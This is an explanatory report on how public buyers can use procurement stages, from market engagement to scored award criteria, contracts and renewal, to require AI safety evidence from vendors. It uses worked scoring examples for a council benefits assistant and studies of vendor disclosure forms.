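# Using public procurement to set AI safety requirements for vendors

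## At which points of a purchase can a public buyer ask about AI safety?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by governments, cities, hospitals and other public bodies, under rules meant to keep competition open and fair. It comes to about 13% of GDP across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. A public buyer decides what to ask suppliers before a purchase, how to compare their offers and what to write into the contract. Those decisions give it some influence over how suppliers work, even where no law on the product exists yet.

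Public buyers began setting such requirements for AI fairly recently. In *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), the Office for AI, then the UK government's unit for AI policy, told departments to check how bidders dealt with bias in their data and whether bidders met technical standards. It also warned that the effects of an AI system often become clear only once people use it. Since then, the typical product has changed from software a department buys once to a service it rents, built on a model that another company trained and may change at any time.

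### The product and the company behind it

Suppose an English city council wants an AI assistant for its benefits office, to answer residents' questions about housing support and draft letters for caseworkers to check. The assistant could state the wrong entitlement, leak a claimant's records or follow instructions that a hostile user has hidden in an uploaded document. These are matters of product-level safety, which covers the accuracy, security and misuse safeguards of the system the council buys. Developer-level safety covers how the company that trained the underlying model tests, secures and releases its models.

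A buyer can't infer much about how well a product works from its developer's safety practices, or the reverse. A company with strict release rules can sell a model that makes errors about housing law, and a small software firm can build an accurate benefits assistant on a model whose developer publishes almost nothing about its testing.

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The UK government now lists the small number of these developers among the difficulties of buying modern AI, along with fast-changing prices and capabilities. A developer may publish a safety framework, which is its policy on what dangerous capabilities it tests for (help with making a biological weapon, for instance) and what it does when it finds them. It may also publish a system card, which reports a particular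 model's tests, risks and safeguards. A system card is useful to the city but does not describe the city's assistant, because the developer tested the model before another firm added instructions, a database of benefit rules and a chat window.

### One purchase, step by step

The *Procurement Act 2023* governs the city's purchase and limits what the city may do with the answers it collects.

**Market engagement** is contact with possible suppliers before a tender opens. US agencies often do it through a request for information. The Cabinet Office, which is in charge of UK procurement policy, lists the lawful purposes in its *Guidance on Preliminary Market Engagement* (2024). They include working out the buyer's requirements, designing the tests for suppliers and bids, and identifying likely contract terms. So the city may ask how suppliers count wrong answers about benefits, whose model they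 use and whether its developer publishes a system card. Suppliers can't be marked down for poor answers at this stage because they haven't bid yet. If the city finds that nobody can supply the figure it had hoped to demand, it can change its plan or drop the purchase.

Fairness rules already apply. The city must publish a notice of the engagement, or explain in the later tender notice why it did not. If one supplier helps write the accuracy test, the city has to remove that supplier's advantage, for example by giving every bidder the same information and enough time to use it. If it cannot, it must exclude the supplier. The city also needs to decide beforehand how it will treat trade secrets, because it may have to share what it learns.

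Before it tendered for an AI agent on GOV.UK, the government's website, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) invited "leading frontier agentic AI capability providers" to talk. It did so in a notice on Find a Tender, the official register of public contracts, and made a national roll-out depend on the results of a pilot. Ordinary buyers are less well equipped for such a conversation. Wired-Gov reported in May 2026 that participants in a workshop held by techUK, the UK technology industry's trade body, heard that buyers rarely request even model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model. Most procurement staff do not know how to read these cards.

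**The tender documents** come next. They set out what the city wants, how it will judge bids and the contract terms. The city can include a non-scored question, which every supplier is asked but which earns no points and does not decide the award. The UK government has drafted questions of this kind about AI. The city can still make answering compulsory. *Module 7* (2024), part of the UK government's training manual for buyers, explains that a buyer may disregard a tender that breaches a procedural requirement in the tender documents. The city can then reject a supplier for leaving a compulsory question blank, but not for the content of its answer.

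**Selection conditions**, which UK law calls conditions of participation, test the supplier rather than its bid. The city might require experience of running a similar service, or a recognised security certificate or its equivalent. It may check the conditions first, so that unsuitable firms drop out early, or at the same time as it assesses the bids. A supplier that fails any condition cannot win the contract, however good its bid, so the law keeps the conditions narrow. According to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Conditions of Participation* (2024), they may concern only the supplier's legal and financial capacity or its technical ability to perform the contract, and they must be proportionate to the contract's nature, complexity and cost. It is legally disputed whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities bear on the ability to run a benefits assistant. The city must not carry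 a supplier's marks from this step into the comparison of bids.

The city also chooses what proof it wants. In a self-attestation, the supplier signs a statement that it meets a requirement. In a third-party assessment, an independent body checks the supplier's claims, which costs everyone more. The Act allows a buyer to demand evidence that a third party can verify, subject to the same proportionality limit. If the city will let a supplier continue while it is still working towards a certificate, the Cabinet Office strongly recommends saying so in the tender notice. Otherwise, firms without the certificate may decide not to bid, while a rival that also lacks it is allowed to continue.

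A bidder may meet a condition with the help of a subcontractor. If the city asks for an ability that only the model's developer has, a reseller can rely on the developer, as long as the developer will perform part of the contract and both companies make a binding commitment to that arrangement. The city must then publish the developer's name in its award notice.

**Award criteria** are the published, weighted measures the city uses to score bids against each other. They must relate to the subject matter of the contract and be clear, measurable and specific. The city could probably use the share of 200 test questions on housing support that the assistant answers correctly, but not a criterion as vague as "the model is safe".

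Whether a safety criterion changes which bid wins depends on its weight and on how the buyer scores price. Suppose the city gives price 40 points, quality of service 50 and safety 10, and two bids tie on quality. The first costs £200,000 and earns all 10 points for safety; the second costs £160,000 and earns 4. If the city, like many buyers, gives the cheapest bid all the price points and scales the rest against it, the second bid gets 40 for price and the first gets 40 × 160/200, which is 32. The second bid then wins by 44 points to 42 on price and safety combined, despite being weaker on safety. The Cabinet Office warns in its *Guidance Assessing Competitive Tenders* that scoring price this way can harm value for money. The city could raise the safety weight, or it could set a minimum safety score and reject any bid below it, whatever the bid's other merits. A minimum of 5 out of 10 would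 remove the cheaper bid. The city has to publish the minimum score and the weights beforehand.

To compare bids, a buyer also needs an answer from each bidder. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that wanted AI translation software and had to judge competing systems on performance. One vendor withheld its accuracy figure, saying it was proprietary. A buyer can partly avoid this problem by testing the product. When two UK departments sought an AI tool for planning decisions in 2025, their competition included a two-week phase in which shortlisted bidders built and demonstrated working prototypes. Such a test can reveal wrong answers about planning rules, but not how a developer protects its models from theft.

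During a multi-stage competition, the city may refine its criteria by adding detail or by fixing a weight within a range it has already published, but it may not add a new criterion. It must have announced that it might refine the criteria, must make any changes before it invites final tenders, and may not make a change that would have altered who got through an earlier round.

**The contract** makes a supplier's promises binding. Many UK buyers sign under a framework agreement, a standing agreement with approved suppliers from which public bodies place individual orders. The Government Commercial Agency (GCA), which runs the largest ones, opened the cloud-services framework described in GCA's *G-Cloud 15* to councils as well as central departments in August 2026. The framework's template schedules let a buyer set performance levels, inspect the supplier's security itself and plan for exit,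 and they include a rectification plan for work that falls short. If the benefits assistant misses an accuracy level written into the city's contract, the supplier has to fix it or face the consequences set out there. The core terms of G-Cloud 15 are fixed, but a buyer can add special terms in the order form. It may want to include a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to pass contract terms on to its own suppliers. Without one, a reseller's promise may not bind the developer.

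At **renewal**, the city can ask about safety again. The Office for AI advised buyers in 2020 to plan for testing over the whole life of a system. That advice is still useful because the developer may have replaced the model several times by the end of a two-year contract. The city can compare the assistant's record with the original answers and decline to renew. It can also run a new competition with different criteria, which the old contract would not have allowed.

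### Staged requirements

In a staged requirement, the buyer addresses the same issue at several of these steps, first asking about it, then requiring or scoring it, and then writing it into the contract and checking it. For example, during market engagement the city asks suppliers how they measure the accuracy of the benefits assistant. In the tender, it scores their results on a common test. The contract then sets a minimum accuracy, and the city repeats the test every six months.

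A single purchase can include all three stages if the buyer asks the first question early enough. Once the tender is open, the buyer cannot add new criteria, so it cannot score the answer to a non-scored question in that tender, however alarming the answer is. The city has to wait for its next purchase, or another public buyer has to take up the issue. The stages are therefore usually spread over several purchases, and they go faster when buyers share their questions and clauses.

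The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies led by the city of San José, has templates for both the purchase and the contract. In March 2024, when it had more than 150 members, it released an AI FactSheet for vendors to fill in during a purchase, with entries on training data, performance and bias. It also released standard contract clauses that require the vendor to complete the FactSheet and keep it accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs and show that it manages bias. Polsky and Doty expected this to spare vendors from filling in a different form for each customer. They wrote in the month of the release, before there were results to report, and Doty worked for San José, so their account comes from people close to the design. Most of the FactSheet concerns the product, so a developer could fill it in honestly and disclose little about how it decides to release a model.

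### How public bodies reach frontier models

The company that signs the contract is the one the city can question and hold to its commitments, and that company is often not the developer.

Some public bodies can buy directly from the developer. In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI. Federal, state, local and tribal governments can use it to order ChatGPT directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, at half price and with no minimum order. The agreement includes GSA's own AI terms. GSA has also written a clause for large language model contracts, 552.239-7001 (the "GSA clause" below). Buying directly is less common than the publicized deals suggest. On GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's new term for AI), agencies are referred to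 a reseller for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and only the Claude and ChatGPT offers are open to cities.

UK buyers mostly go through an intermediary. Under the previous version of G-Cloud, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not listed on government frameworks in their own right, and the government pointed buyers to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services, which resell access to models. The government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not purchases, and ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* noted that the one with OpenAI is not legally binding. DSIT used a quite small intermediary, OpenRouter, which connects customers to many developers' models, and paid £104,000 for a year's access, according to Find Tender's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025). That value fell below the threshold at which the rules on market engagement apply.

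In Digital Marketplace's *Anthropic (Claude)*, an entry on the current framework, a reseller called Generation Digital answers G-Cloud 15's standard questions about Anthropic's product. The form has fields for encryption, penetration tests, staff vetting and social value, but none for the developer's tests of its models. "Constitutional AI Alignment" appears only as a selling point that the reseller typed in. The reseller cites "our SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications" (two security standards) in one field but answers "No" to ISO/IEC 27001 certification in another. Perhaps the first answer describes Anthropic and the second the reseller, but the city would have to ask. The reseller says the free trial runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The city would have to follow Anthropic's acceptable use policy, but it could hold Anthropic to its own terms only if the reseller can pass them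 on.

The ordering method also affects how a buyer can ask about safety. GCA lets buyers with simple, low-value needs order from G-Cloud 15 without a competition. The buyer lists its requirements, filters the catalogue and must choose the cheapest service that fits. It can include a safety requirement, but it cannot reward a supplier for exceeding it. To score safety, the buyer has to run a competition among the framework's suppliers with its own criteria.

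The remaining route is to buy another firm's product with the model built in. ICS.AI, which sells assistants to councils and hospitals, runs its platform on several language models so that customers need not commit to one developer, according to Compare the Cloud's *ICS.AI expands to 319 AI solutions on G-Cloud 15*, which relays the vendor's own account. If the vendor switches models, an answer about one developer's safety practices may no longer apply. Participants at the techUK workshop heard that suppliers regularly activate AI inside products already under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge and often with no contract term to govern it, Wired-Gov reported. If a city did not ask about AI safety before signing, it can no longer score the vendor's answer and has to negotiate a contract change or wait for renewal.

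## What is gained by asking questions that carry no score?

A city that has never bought an AI system doesn't know which safety questions its suppliers can answer, so it makes sense to ask some before scoring any. The Cabinet Office published the UK government's unscored questions about AI in *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024), one of the procurement policy notes it uses to advise public buyers. It reissued the note as *PPN 017* (2025) when the Procurement Act took effect in February 2025, with new legal terminology and the same policy.

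The note covers central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies, which work at some distance from ministers. Councils and other public buyers can choose to follow it. Procurement Pathway's *PPN 017 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement*, an official summary, excludes special regime contracts, such as those for defence. Even departments the note covers don't have to ask the questions, which the Cabinet Office offers as examples.

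Two of the three questions are about how the supplier wrote its tender. One is a yes-or-no question about whether the supplier used AI tools in any part of it, and the other is an open-ended version. Both ask the supplier to confirm that it checked any AI-written text, because language models can produce plausible but false statements. The remaining question asks whether the products or services on offer use AI and, if so, how. It is the only one relevant to the safety of what the buyer will receive, and it doesn't ask for test results or the name of the company that trained the model.

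For the city's benefits assistant, the answer to this delivery question is obviously yes. The question is more useful when the buyer doesn't think it is buying AI. The Cabinet Office gives the example of a department that wants video conferencing and specifies call quality and the number of users. A supplier may offer a service that also transcribes meetings with generative AI, and the department then has to decide whether to let the supplier train models on the transcripts.

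"For information only" means that buyers should neither score the answers nor take them into account when they assess a tender. This is stricter than giving the question a weight of zero, because an evaluator also can't use an answer to break a tie or lower the quality score because the answer made her uneasy. Buyers also may not discriminate against particular suppliers when they interpret the answers. These limits apply only to the example questions. A buyer can still ask and score other questions about AI if they are lawful and specific to its needs, and if the tender notice or documents set out how it will score them. The city could therefore ask the delivery question for information and, in the same tender, award points for accuracy on housing questions.

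### What buyers and suppliers can learn

Vendors don't always volunteer what a buyer needs to know. City employees interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) described vendors that gave no basic information about their AI systems unless someone asked. Some staff, particularly in smaller cities, were unsure what to ask. One team bought a chatbot service without ever discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. A short list of questions would have helped that team, whether or not the answers were scored.

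The buyer can also find out what the market can supply, which is most useful before it writes the tender. City of York Council used a market engagement notice, *AI Policy Tool* (2025), to seek information from possible suppliers of an AI assistant for children's social workers. Suppose ten firms reply to a notice like that and only two can show how often their assistant misstates a policy. The council then knows that a strict accuracy requirement would leave it with two bidders, and that it may have to test accuracy itself.

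An unscored question gives suppliers early notice of a later requirement. A firm that has never measured its error rate needs time to build a test and keep records. If it answers "we don't measure this", it loses no points in the current tender and has some months to prepare for the next one. It will prepare only if it expects the buyer to score the answer eventually, so the buyer should say that it plans to. It is unclear whether AI suppliers respond to such warnings, although other fields have some experience with tools like the UK's Modern Slavery Assessment Tool, a questionnaire about forced labour in supply chains.

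Asking also shows which questions vendors cannot answer. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, reports that many vendors said they build on another company's model and have no access to information about its training data. Several wanted the form to include a standard list of common models. A buyer who repeatedly hears that vendors lack training data information can ask resellers which model they use and how they tested their own product instead.

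### When an answer worries the buyer

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, criticised the UK note soon after it came out. *Did you use AI to write this tender?* argues that the Cabinet Office wanted too much unscored information about how suppliers write their bids, and left unscored the information about delivery that buyers have a duty to assess.

Sanchez-Graells argues that a buyer can hardly act lawfully on answers to the bid-writing questions. If it examines AI-written tenders more closely than others, it may breach the principle of equal treatment. If it lets the answer influence its assessment, it may breach the duty of good administration by considering irrelevant information. *Improving AI transparency in procurement*, a law firm commentary by Whittaker, warns buyers of the same two risks. The Cabinet Office compares AI tools to human bid writers, but Sanchez-Graells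 knew of no guidance that tells buyers to check whether bidders used one, and a hired writer may use AI without the supplier's knowledge. He proposes that buyers ask every bidder to confirm that its tender is correct and reflects what it will deliver, remind bidders of the penalties for misleading information, and enforce those penalties. Under similar Scottish guidance on Procurement Journey, buyers should tell bidders that they are responsible for checking their bids. Sanchez-Graells's criticism seems right for bid writing, since a false claim about staffing does the same damage whether a person or an AI drafted it.

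Asking whether suppliers will use AI to deliver a service raises a harder problem. Sanchez-Graells pointed out that such use nearly always affects the specification, the award criteria or the contract terms. A buyer that labels the question "for information only" may lead suppliers to think that using AI is up to them.

Suppose a city tenders for a call-handling service for its benefits office. One bidder discloses that an AI system will tell callers how much support they can expect, and that no staff member will check the figure. The city has published criteria for price, staffing and waiting times but none for accuracy, so it is not allowed to mark the bid down for this. The bid may well be the cheapest.

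The city can first seek clarification by asking how often the system is wrong, whether a caller can reach a person and what happens after a mistake. To treat bidders equally, it should put the same questions to rivals whose human staff will give the estimates. It can also carry out due diligence in proportion to the risk, for which the Cabinet Office suggests site visits and supplier presentations. If these checks show that the service would break a requirement in the tender documents, for instance that all advice must follow current benefit rules, the city can reject the bid for failing that requirement, not for using AI. If the tender documents contain no such requirement, the city will know more about the service but will have no more freedom to reject the bid.

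The city can also use contract terms. In the video-conferencing example, the Cabinet Office expects departments to state in the contract that the supplier may not train models on meeting data without written approval. The city should ideally publish a term like this with the tender and apply it to any bidder that uses AI, so that a bidder's answer about AI use only determines whether the term takes effect. If the city raises the term after choosing a winner, the winner may ask for more money, and losing bidders may complain that they priced a different contract. As a last resort, the city can cancel the tender and start again with an accuracy criterion.

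The city could have avoided most of this trouble by asking about AI during market engagement. But the Cabinet Office suggests adding the disclosure questions to the invitation to tender, after the buyer has fixed its criteria.

### False, empty and cautious answers

A supplier that lies about using AI to write its bid runs little risk. In 2024, *UK Procurement Updates*, from Winning the Business, the blog of an association of bid professionals, noted that nobody can detect AI use with complete certainty and that the Cabinet Office had set out no consequence for a false answer. A supplier that admits to using AI has more to worry about, because its bid team may fear that buyers will mark it down even if the question is labelled as unscored.

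The law lets buyers exclude suppliers for giving misleading information. The wording Sanchez-Graells quoted from the older regulations covers information that "may have a material influence" on exclusion, selection or award. A supplier could argue that an answer the buyer must disregard can't have had that influence. It isn't clear that the argument would succeed, but a buyer that wants to rely on an unscored answer would be safer writing it into the contract, as the GovAI Coalition's standard clauses do with the FactSheet.

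Empty answers are probably the more common problem, and there is some evidence of it in the history of the GovAI Coalition, which was formed partly because vendors were reluctant to answer. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, staff found companies hesitant when asked about privacy and data use, and proposed to other agencies that they join forces. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition counted more than 850 by August 2025. A vendor that wants to join the coalition or sell to its members now usually has to submit a FactSheet first. The FactSheet is in effect unscored, because the coalition checks mainly that it is complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

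Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets, each answering 23 open-ended questions, and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. They scored each vendor's disclosure from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Vendors were fairly open about what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for describing intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Disclosure about performance was about as bad. 21 vendors reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Another vendor claimed 90% accuracy in internal testing but did not describe the test data. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a city could not have compared two products on the same data.

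The interviews help explain this. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of FactSheets, and some vendors treated the form as an advertisement. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also knew that competitors could obtain their answers under public-records laws, and they withheld methods they regarded as their advantage. Smaller firms without lawyers worried about this most. A UK buyer may also have to share what suppliers tell it, but it can ask for less sensitive evidence. For example, a supplier could demonstrate its product on the buyer's own test questions, which would show a rival little about how the product works.

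Some of the thin answers were still useful. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", and an agency can respond by describing its use case and asking again. A privacy specialist in a large city recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap. The two could then work on the problem together. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the FactSheet to start conversations and seek technical assurance elsewhere, such as from independent audits, pilots or their own tests. They also advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheet answers alone.

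The study has limits. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, and their 39 forms come from a group of hundreds of vendors. They had no scored version of the questions to compare with, so they can't show that vendors left out numbers because the questions carried no points. Points would give a vendor a reason to report an accuracy figure, but also to choose the easiest test. The vendor that trusted the city might have been less frank if its answer could have lost it the contract.

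### More specific questions, or fewer forms

GovRAMP, a US organisation that vets the security of cloud products for state and local governments, gives its members much more pointed questions in *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) than the Cabinet Office does. Members can ask whether the AI can only summarise or can also change settings and take decisions, whether a person has to confirm consequential actions, whether the agency can stay on an older version of the model, and how much notice it will get of a change. GovRAMP also describes good answers, which helps staff who have never seen one. For instance, it wants AI features to be off by default and claims about data use to be verifiable. It advises agencies to talk to an engineer instead of a salesperson, and to repeat the questions during the contract because providers often add AI through routine updates.

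GovRAMP suggests that agencies request documents the provider may already have, alongside a questionnaire or in place of one. Its list includes a model card, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for how an organisation manages AI) and documents showing alignment with the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. This saves small suppliers work, and a document written for many readers is harder to tailor to what one buyer wants to hear. But the city can't learn from a management certificate whether its assistant gets housing support right. The list also includes a GovAI Coalition vendor template. If that template is the FactSheet, an agency may receive the same thin answers that Kuehnert and colleagues read.

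The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) covers nine themes, from data use to what happens when the customer leaves. For each theme, it lists questions to ask, what to check for in a good answer and what to record in writing. On testing, the buyer asks how the supplier has tested the system for this type of use, looks for evidence and not just assurances, and records what testing it expects before and after deployment. The written record is the most useful addition because it can turn a supplier's answer, such as one about updates, into a promise. Buyers need not ask every question and should concentrate on uses where a failure would do more harm.

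Parts of the Australian guide are written for private businesses, which can choose the supplier whose answers they like. A public buyer can use the guide freely during market engagement but would have to turn its checks into published criteria before relying on them in a tender. Neither the Australian nor the American list includes a question about how a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, which a questionnaire for frontier developers would need.

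Questions for vendors don't help if staff buy AI without asking them. Staff interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* described colleagues who bought cheap AI subscriptions on a government purchasing card, or joined another government's existing contract, often with no chance to add questions or terms. Three cities had set up AI reviews outside the procurement process, and these can also cover free and low-cost tools.

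### Who asks, and whether it has changed anything

Few UK bodies seem to have adopted the Cabinet Office's questions, though the record is patchy. In an informal LinkedIn poll run by the bid professionals' association shortly before the 2024 note, 15% of 275 respondents said a buyer had asked about AI in their bids. Several public bodies later answered the same freedom-of-information request, which covered September 2024 to September 2025. Dover District Council and East Cambridgeshire District Council (2025) had collected no declarations about AI in bids. The Welsh Government (2025) had not asked systematically, but may have done so in particular tenders. The note is optional for councils, so none of this amounts to a breach, and the request did not cover the departments the note mainly addresses.

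Winchester City Council (2025) added the questions to its templates for larger contracts and had used them in one tender, in June 2025. Three bidders declared that they had used AI to write their responses, and four declared that they had not. These seven answers suggest that at least some suppliers will admit to using AI when the buyer has promised not to score the answer, though they can't show how many suppliers tell the truth.

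All these figures concern bid writing. No one appears to have published counts of answers to the delivery question, or evaluated whether either version of the UK note changed what suppliers disclose, how they test their products or what buyers put in contracts. GovRAMP published its guide in August 2026, so it is too early to expect results from it. An evaluation of the UK questions would have to follow the same suppliers through several tenders and compare what they could show each time. The Cabinet Office did not ask departments to report the answers centrally, so a researcher would have to collect them tender by tender.

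## How do unscored answers become scored criteria?

A buyer that has collected unscored answers can use them to write a criterion for its next tender. The hard part is usually deciding what evaluators will score. "How do you make sure the assistant's answers are correct?" is a good question for a meeting with suppliers, but in a tender suppliers would answer it with essays, and the buyer would reward the best bid writer.

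### From an answer to a requirement

The English city that wants a benefits assistant can start by looking at how much the old answers differ. If every supplier encrypts claimants' records, points for encryption won't change who wins, so the city may as well make encryption compulsory. If no supplier can answer a question, the city has asked too early or asked the wrong thing. A question is worth scoring when some suppliers answer it well and others badly, and the difference matters to residents. Test results fit this description, since just over half of the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read contained none.

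The city then replaces the question with a requirement and names the evidence it will accept. *The AI-RFX Procurement Framework*, a set of open-source templates, has one for a request for information and another for the later request for proposals, in which the buyer sets requirements, criteria and evidence. For the benefits assistant, the requirement might be that the supplier measures wrong answers about housing support and corrects their causes. The evidence might be test results, with the test questions attached, and a log of corrections.

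The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* recommends that buyers look at precision and recall as well as accuracy, and ask technical experts what each kind of error would mean in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test households are entitled to a payment. The assistant tells 60 households that they qualify and is right about 54 of them. Its accuracy is 94.8%, because it is also right about 894 of the 900 households that don't qualify. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 90%. Its recall, the share of entitled households that it finds, is only 54%, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for a product that misses almost half of the households that are owed money.

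The city can run the test itself, which takes staff time but puts every bidder through the same questions. It can accept the supplier's own results, which are easier to obtain but which the supplier can more easily skew in its own favor. Or it can ask for an independent check. For small purchases and orders from framework agreements, the Open Contracting Partnership suggests lighter checks, such as standard security documents and clear service levels.

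### A condition, a threshold or a weight

A selection condition makes sense for evidence of the company's ability to perform the contract, such as experience running a service in which it tracked and corrected errors. A minimum threshold rules out bids with a failing the city would not accept at any price. A weighted score is for something the city wants more of and will pay for.

The weights determine how much the city will pay, and buyers can easily misjudge this. Suppose supplier A bids £1.00m for the assistant and supplier B bids £1.25m. Both earn 80% of the marks for quality, which includes accuracy on the city's own test. On safety, meaning how well the supplier finds and corrects wrong answers, A earns 20% and B earns 90%. The city calculates each supplier's price score by dividing the lowest bid by that supplier's bid, then multiplying by the weight for price.

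| Weights | Bid | Price | Quality | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 40, quality 50, safety 10 | A | 40 | 40 | 2 | **82** |
| | B | 32 | 40 | 9 | 81 |
| Price 40, quality 40, safety 20 | A | 40 | 32 | 4 | 76 |
| | B | 32 | 32 | 18 | **82** |

With safety at 10 points, A wins even though it can show almost nothing about its errors, because it leads by 8 points on price and B leads by only 7 on safety. If the city moves 10 points from quality to safety, B's safety lead doubles to 14 points and B wins. Because the bids tie on quality, B wins once safety is worth more than about 11.4 points (8 divided by 0.7).

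The city can also work out what its weights mean in money. B would have won with any bid below about £1.21m at a safety weight of 10, and below about £1.54m at a weight of 20. With the doubled weight, the city would therefore pay up to 54% more than A's price for B's better record on errors. It may well want to pay that much, but it should do this calculation before it publishes the weights.

A minimum safety score of 50% excludes A, however heavily safety is weighted. It also leaves B without a competitor, and if B expects that, it has little reason to keep its price down. The old unscored answers give the city a rough idea of how many firms would meet the minimum. A city can combine the two methods by setting a low minimum and awarding points above it.

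The price formula also lets a third bid change which of the other two wins. Suppose a third supplier, C, bids £0.50m for a poor product that earns 40% on quality and nothing on safety. With the original weights, C's low price halves the price scores of the other two bids, to 20 for A and 16 for B. A now has 62 points, B has 65 and C has 60, so B wins even though neither A nor B changed its bid. If a safety threshold removes C before the city scores prices, A wins again. The city should therefore state in the tender documents whether the "lowest price" includes bids that fail a threshold.

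### The marking scale

Evaluators need to know what a 20% answer looks like and how it differs from a 90% answer. *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), a workbook from the World Economic Forum, is a good source of raw material because it pairs each sample question with things to look for in the reply. Beside a question about how the supplier tests its system, for example, it lists evidence that the supplier has tested it and that experts in the field took part. These prompts are not yet a scale, since they carry no marks and a supplier could satisfy most of them with a paragraph. The city has to put them in order and attach evidence to each step. For wrong answers about housing support, it might publish something like this:

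| Mark | What the bidder shows |
|---|---|
| 0% | It does not measure wrong answers |
| 20% | It names a measure but gives no result |
| 50% | It gives a result and the test questions behind it |
| 90% | It also separates types of error and provides a log of corrections |
| 100% | An independent body has also repeated the test |

On this scale, supplier A did no more than name a measure. The 50% threshold now means that the city rejects any bidder that can't produce a test result and the questions used in the test. But the scale rewards evidence rather than performance, so a supplier could earn 90% by thoroughly documenting a terrible product. The city therefore scores accuracy separately under quality, and it would be wise to set a minimum there too.

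The city can test the scale on the answers it already holds. If one evaluator gives an answer 20% and another gives it 90%, the descriptions are too vague, and the city is much better off discovering this before a losing bidder does. The Open Contracting Partnership also advises buyers to keep detailed records of their criteria, scores and decisions.

Some purchases need fewer requirements than others, so *AI Procurement in a Box* has buyers answer eight yes-or-no questions about risk before they choose requirements. For a project in an area of public interest, such as health or social assistance, it advises giving more weight to whether the supplier understands the problem. Many councils probably lack the skills to judge a system's performance, and the guide advises buyers in that position to add questions about past uses and independent audits.

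### A start date, and whether suppliers will act on it

Once it has a criterion, the city can announce the date from which its tenders will include it. Whether suppliers use the time to prepare depends on what they expect to gain, which a simple rule can illustrate. A supplier complies early if

*p* × *g* × *M* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the buyer will score the requirement, *g* is the resulting gain in the supplier's chance of winning, *M* is the profit margin at stake, discounted because it comes later, and *C* is the cost of complying. This is an illustration, not a finding about how firms behave, and the figures that follow are invented.

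Suppose a supplier would have to spend £60,000 to test its assistant properly and keep a log of corrections. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the city will score this work. If the city does, the supplier expects compliance to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and it values the margin on the contract at £400,000. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × £400,000, or £40,000, which is less than the work would cost, so the supplier waits. If the city publishes a date for scoring and a draft marking scale, and the supplier now thinks scoring is 90% likely, the expected gain rises to £72,000 and the work is worth doing.

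The weight also matters. In the example with 10 points for safety, A won with a score of 20%, so it had no reason to spend anything. Under a threshold of 50%, A would have no chance of winning with that score. The margin at stake grows if several cities adopt the same criterion and shrinks if the start date is years away. Postponements lower *p*, as happened with cybersecurity certification for US defence contractors.

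The rule ignores timing and benefits from outside the tender. A firm that can comply in a month can wait until the city publishes the tender, so *g* should count only the advantage of starting early over starting late. Better testing may also win private customers or prevent a lawsuit, which would justify the cost whatever the city does.

### RM6200: questions without marks

UK buyers have for some time had ready-made "screening questions" that they may add to a tender with an ethical dimension. *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers* lists them; RM6200 is a government purchasing agreement for AI services. The questions cover bias, human control, security, maintenance and the skills of the supplier's team. Buyers can ask whether the supplier would allow independent audits and, if not, why. They can also ask what training data the supplier used and what types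 of audit the model went through.

Buyers who use the list are told to state in the invitation to tender that the supplier's answers "count". This goes further than the information-only questions in PPN 017. But the list has no pass mark, weights or descriptions of a good answer, so each buyer has to supply them. Some questions would convert easily. For example, a buyer could require consent to an audit as a condition of the contract, or give points for an existing audit report. But it is hard to see how a buyer would mark the supplier's process for ensuring that its developers adopt "an ethical mindset", except by how well the answer is written.

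Many of the questions in the RM6200 list are nearly identical to those in *AI Procurement in a Box*, so a buyer could borrow that workbook's prompts. For the ethical mindset, the workbook suggests looking for staff training on what happens when a system produces a biased or wrong output. A buyer can at least check whether such training took place. The RM6200 list is undated and repeats several questions word for word, which suggests that nobody edited it with scoring in mind. It is unclear how many buyers have used the list, or whether RM6200 still takes orders.

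### AI Management Essentials: a requirement the UK dropped

The UK government came closer to a common requirement with AI Management Essentials (AIME), a self-assessment tool from DSIT, the science and technology department. In early 2024 DSIT said AIME would launch later that year, alongside other steps to improve procurement, but by November it was a draft for consultation. DSIT planned a questionnaire, a rating for each section calculated from the supplier's own answers, and a list of suggested improvements, but published only the questionnaire.

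The tool was meant to assess how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular product works. DSIT was considering requiring companies that sell AI to the government to complete it and demonstrate a baseline of good management. This would in effect have been a selection condition based on self-attestation.

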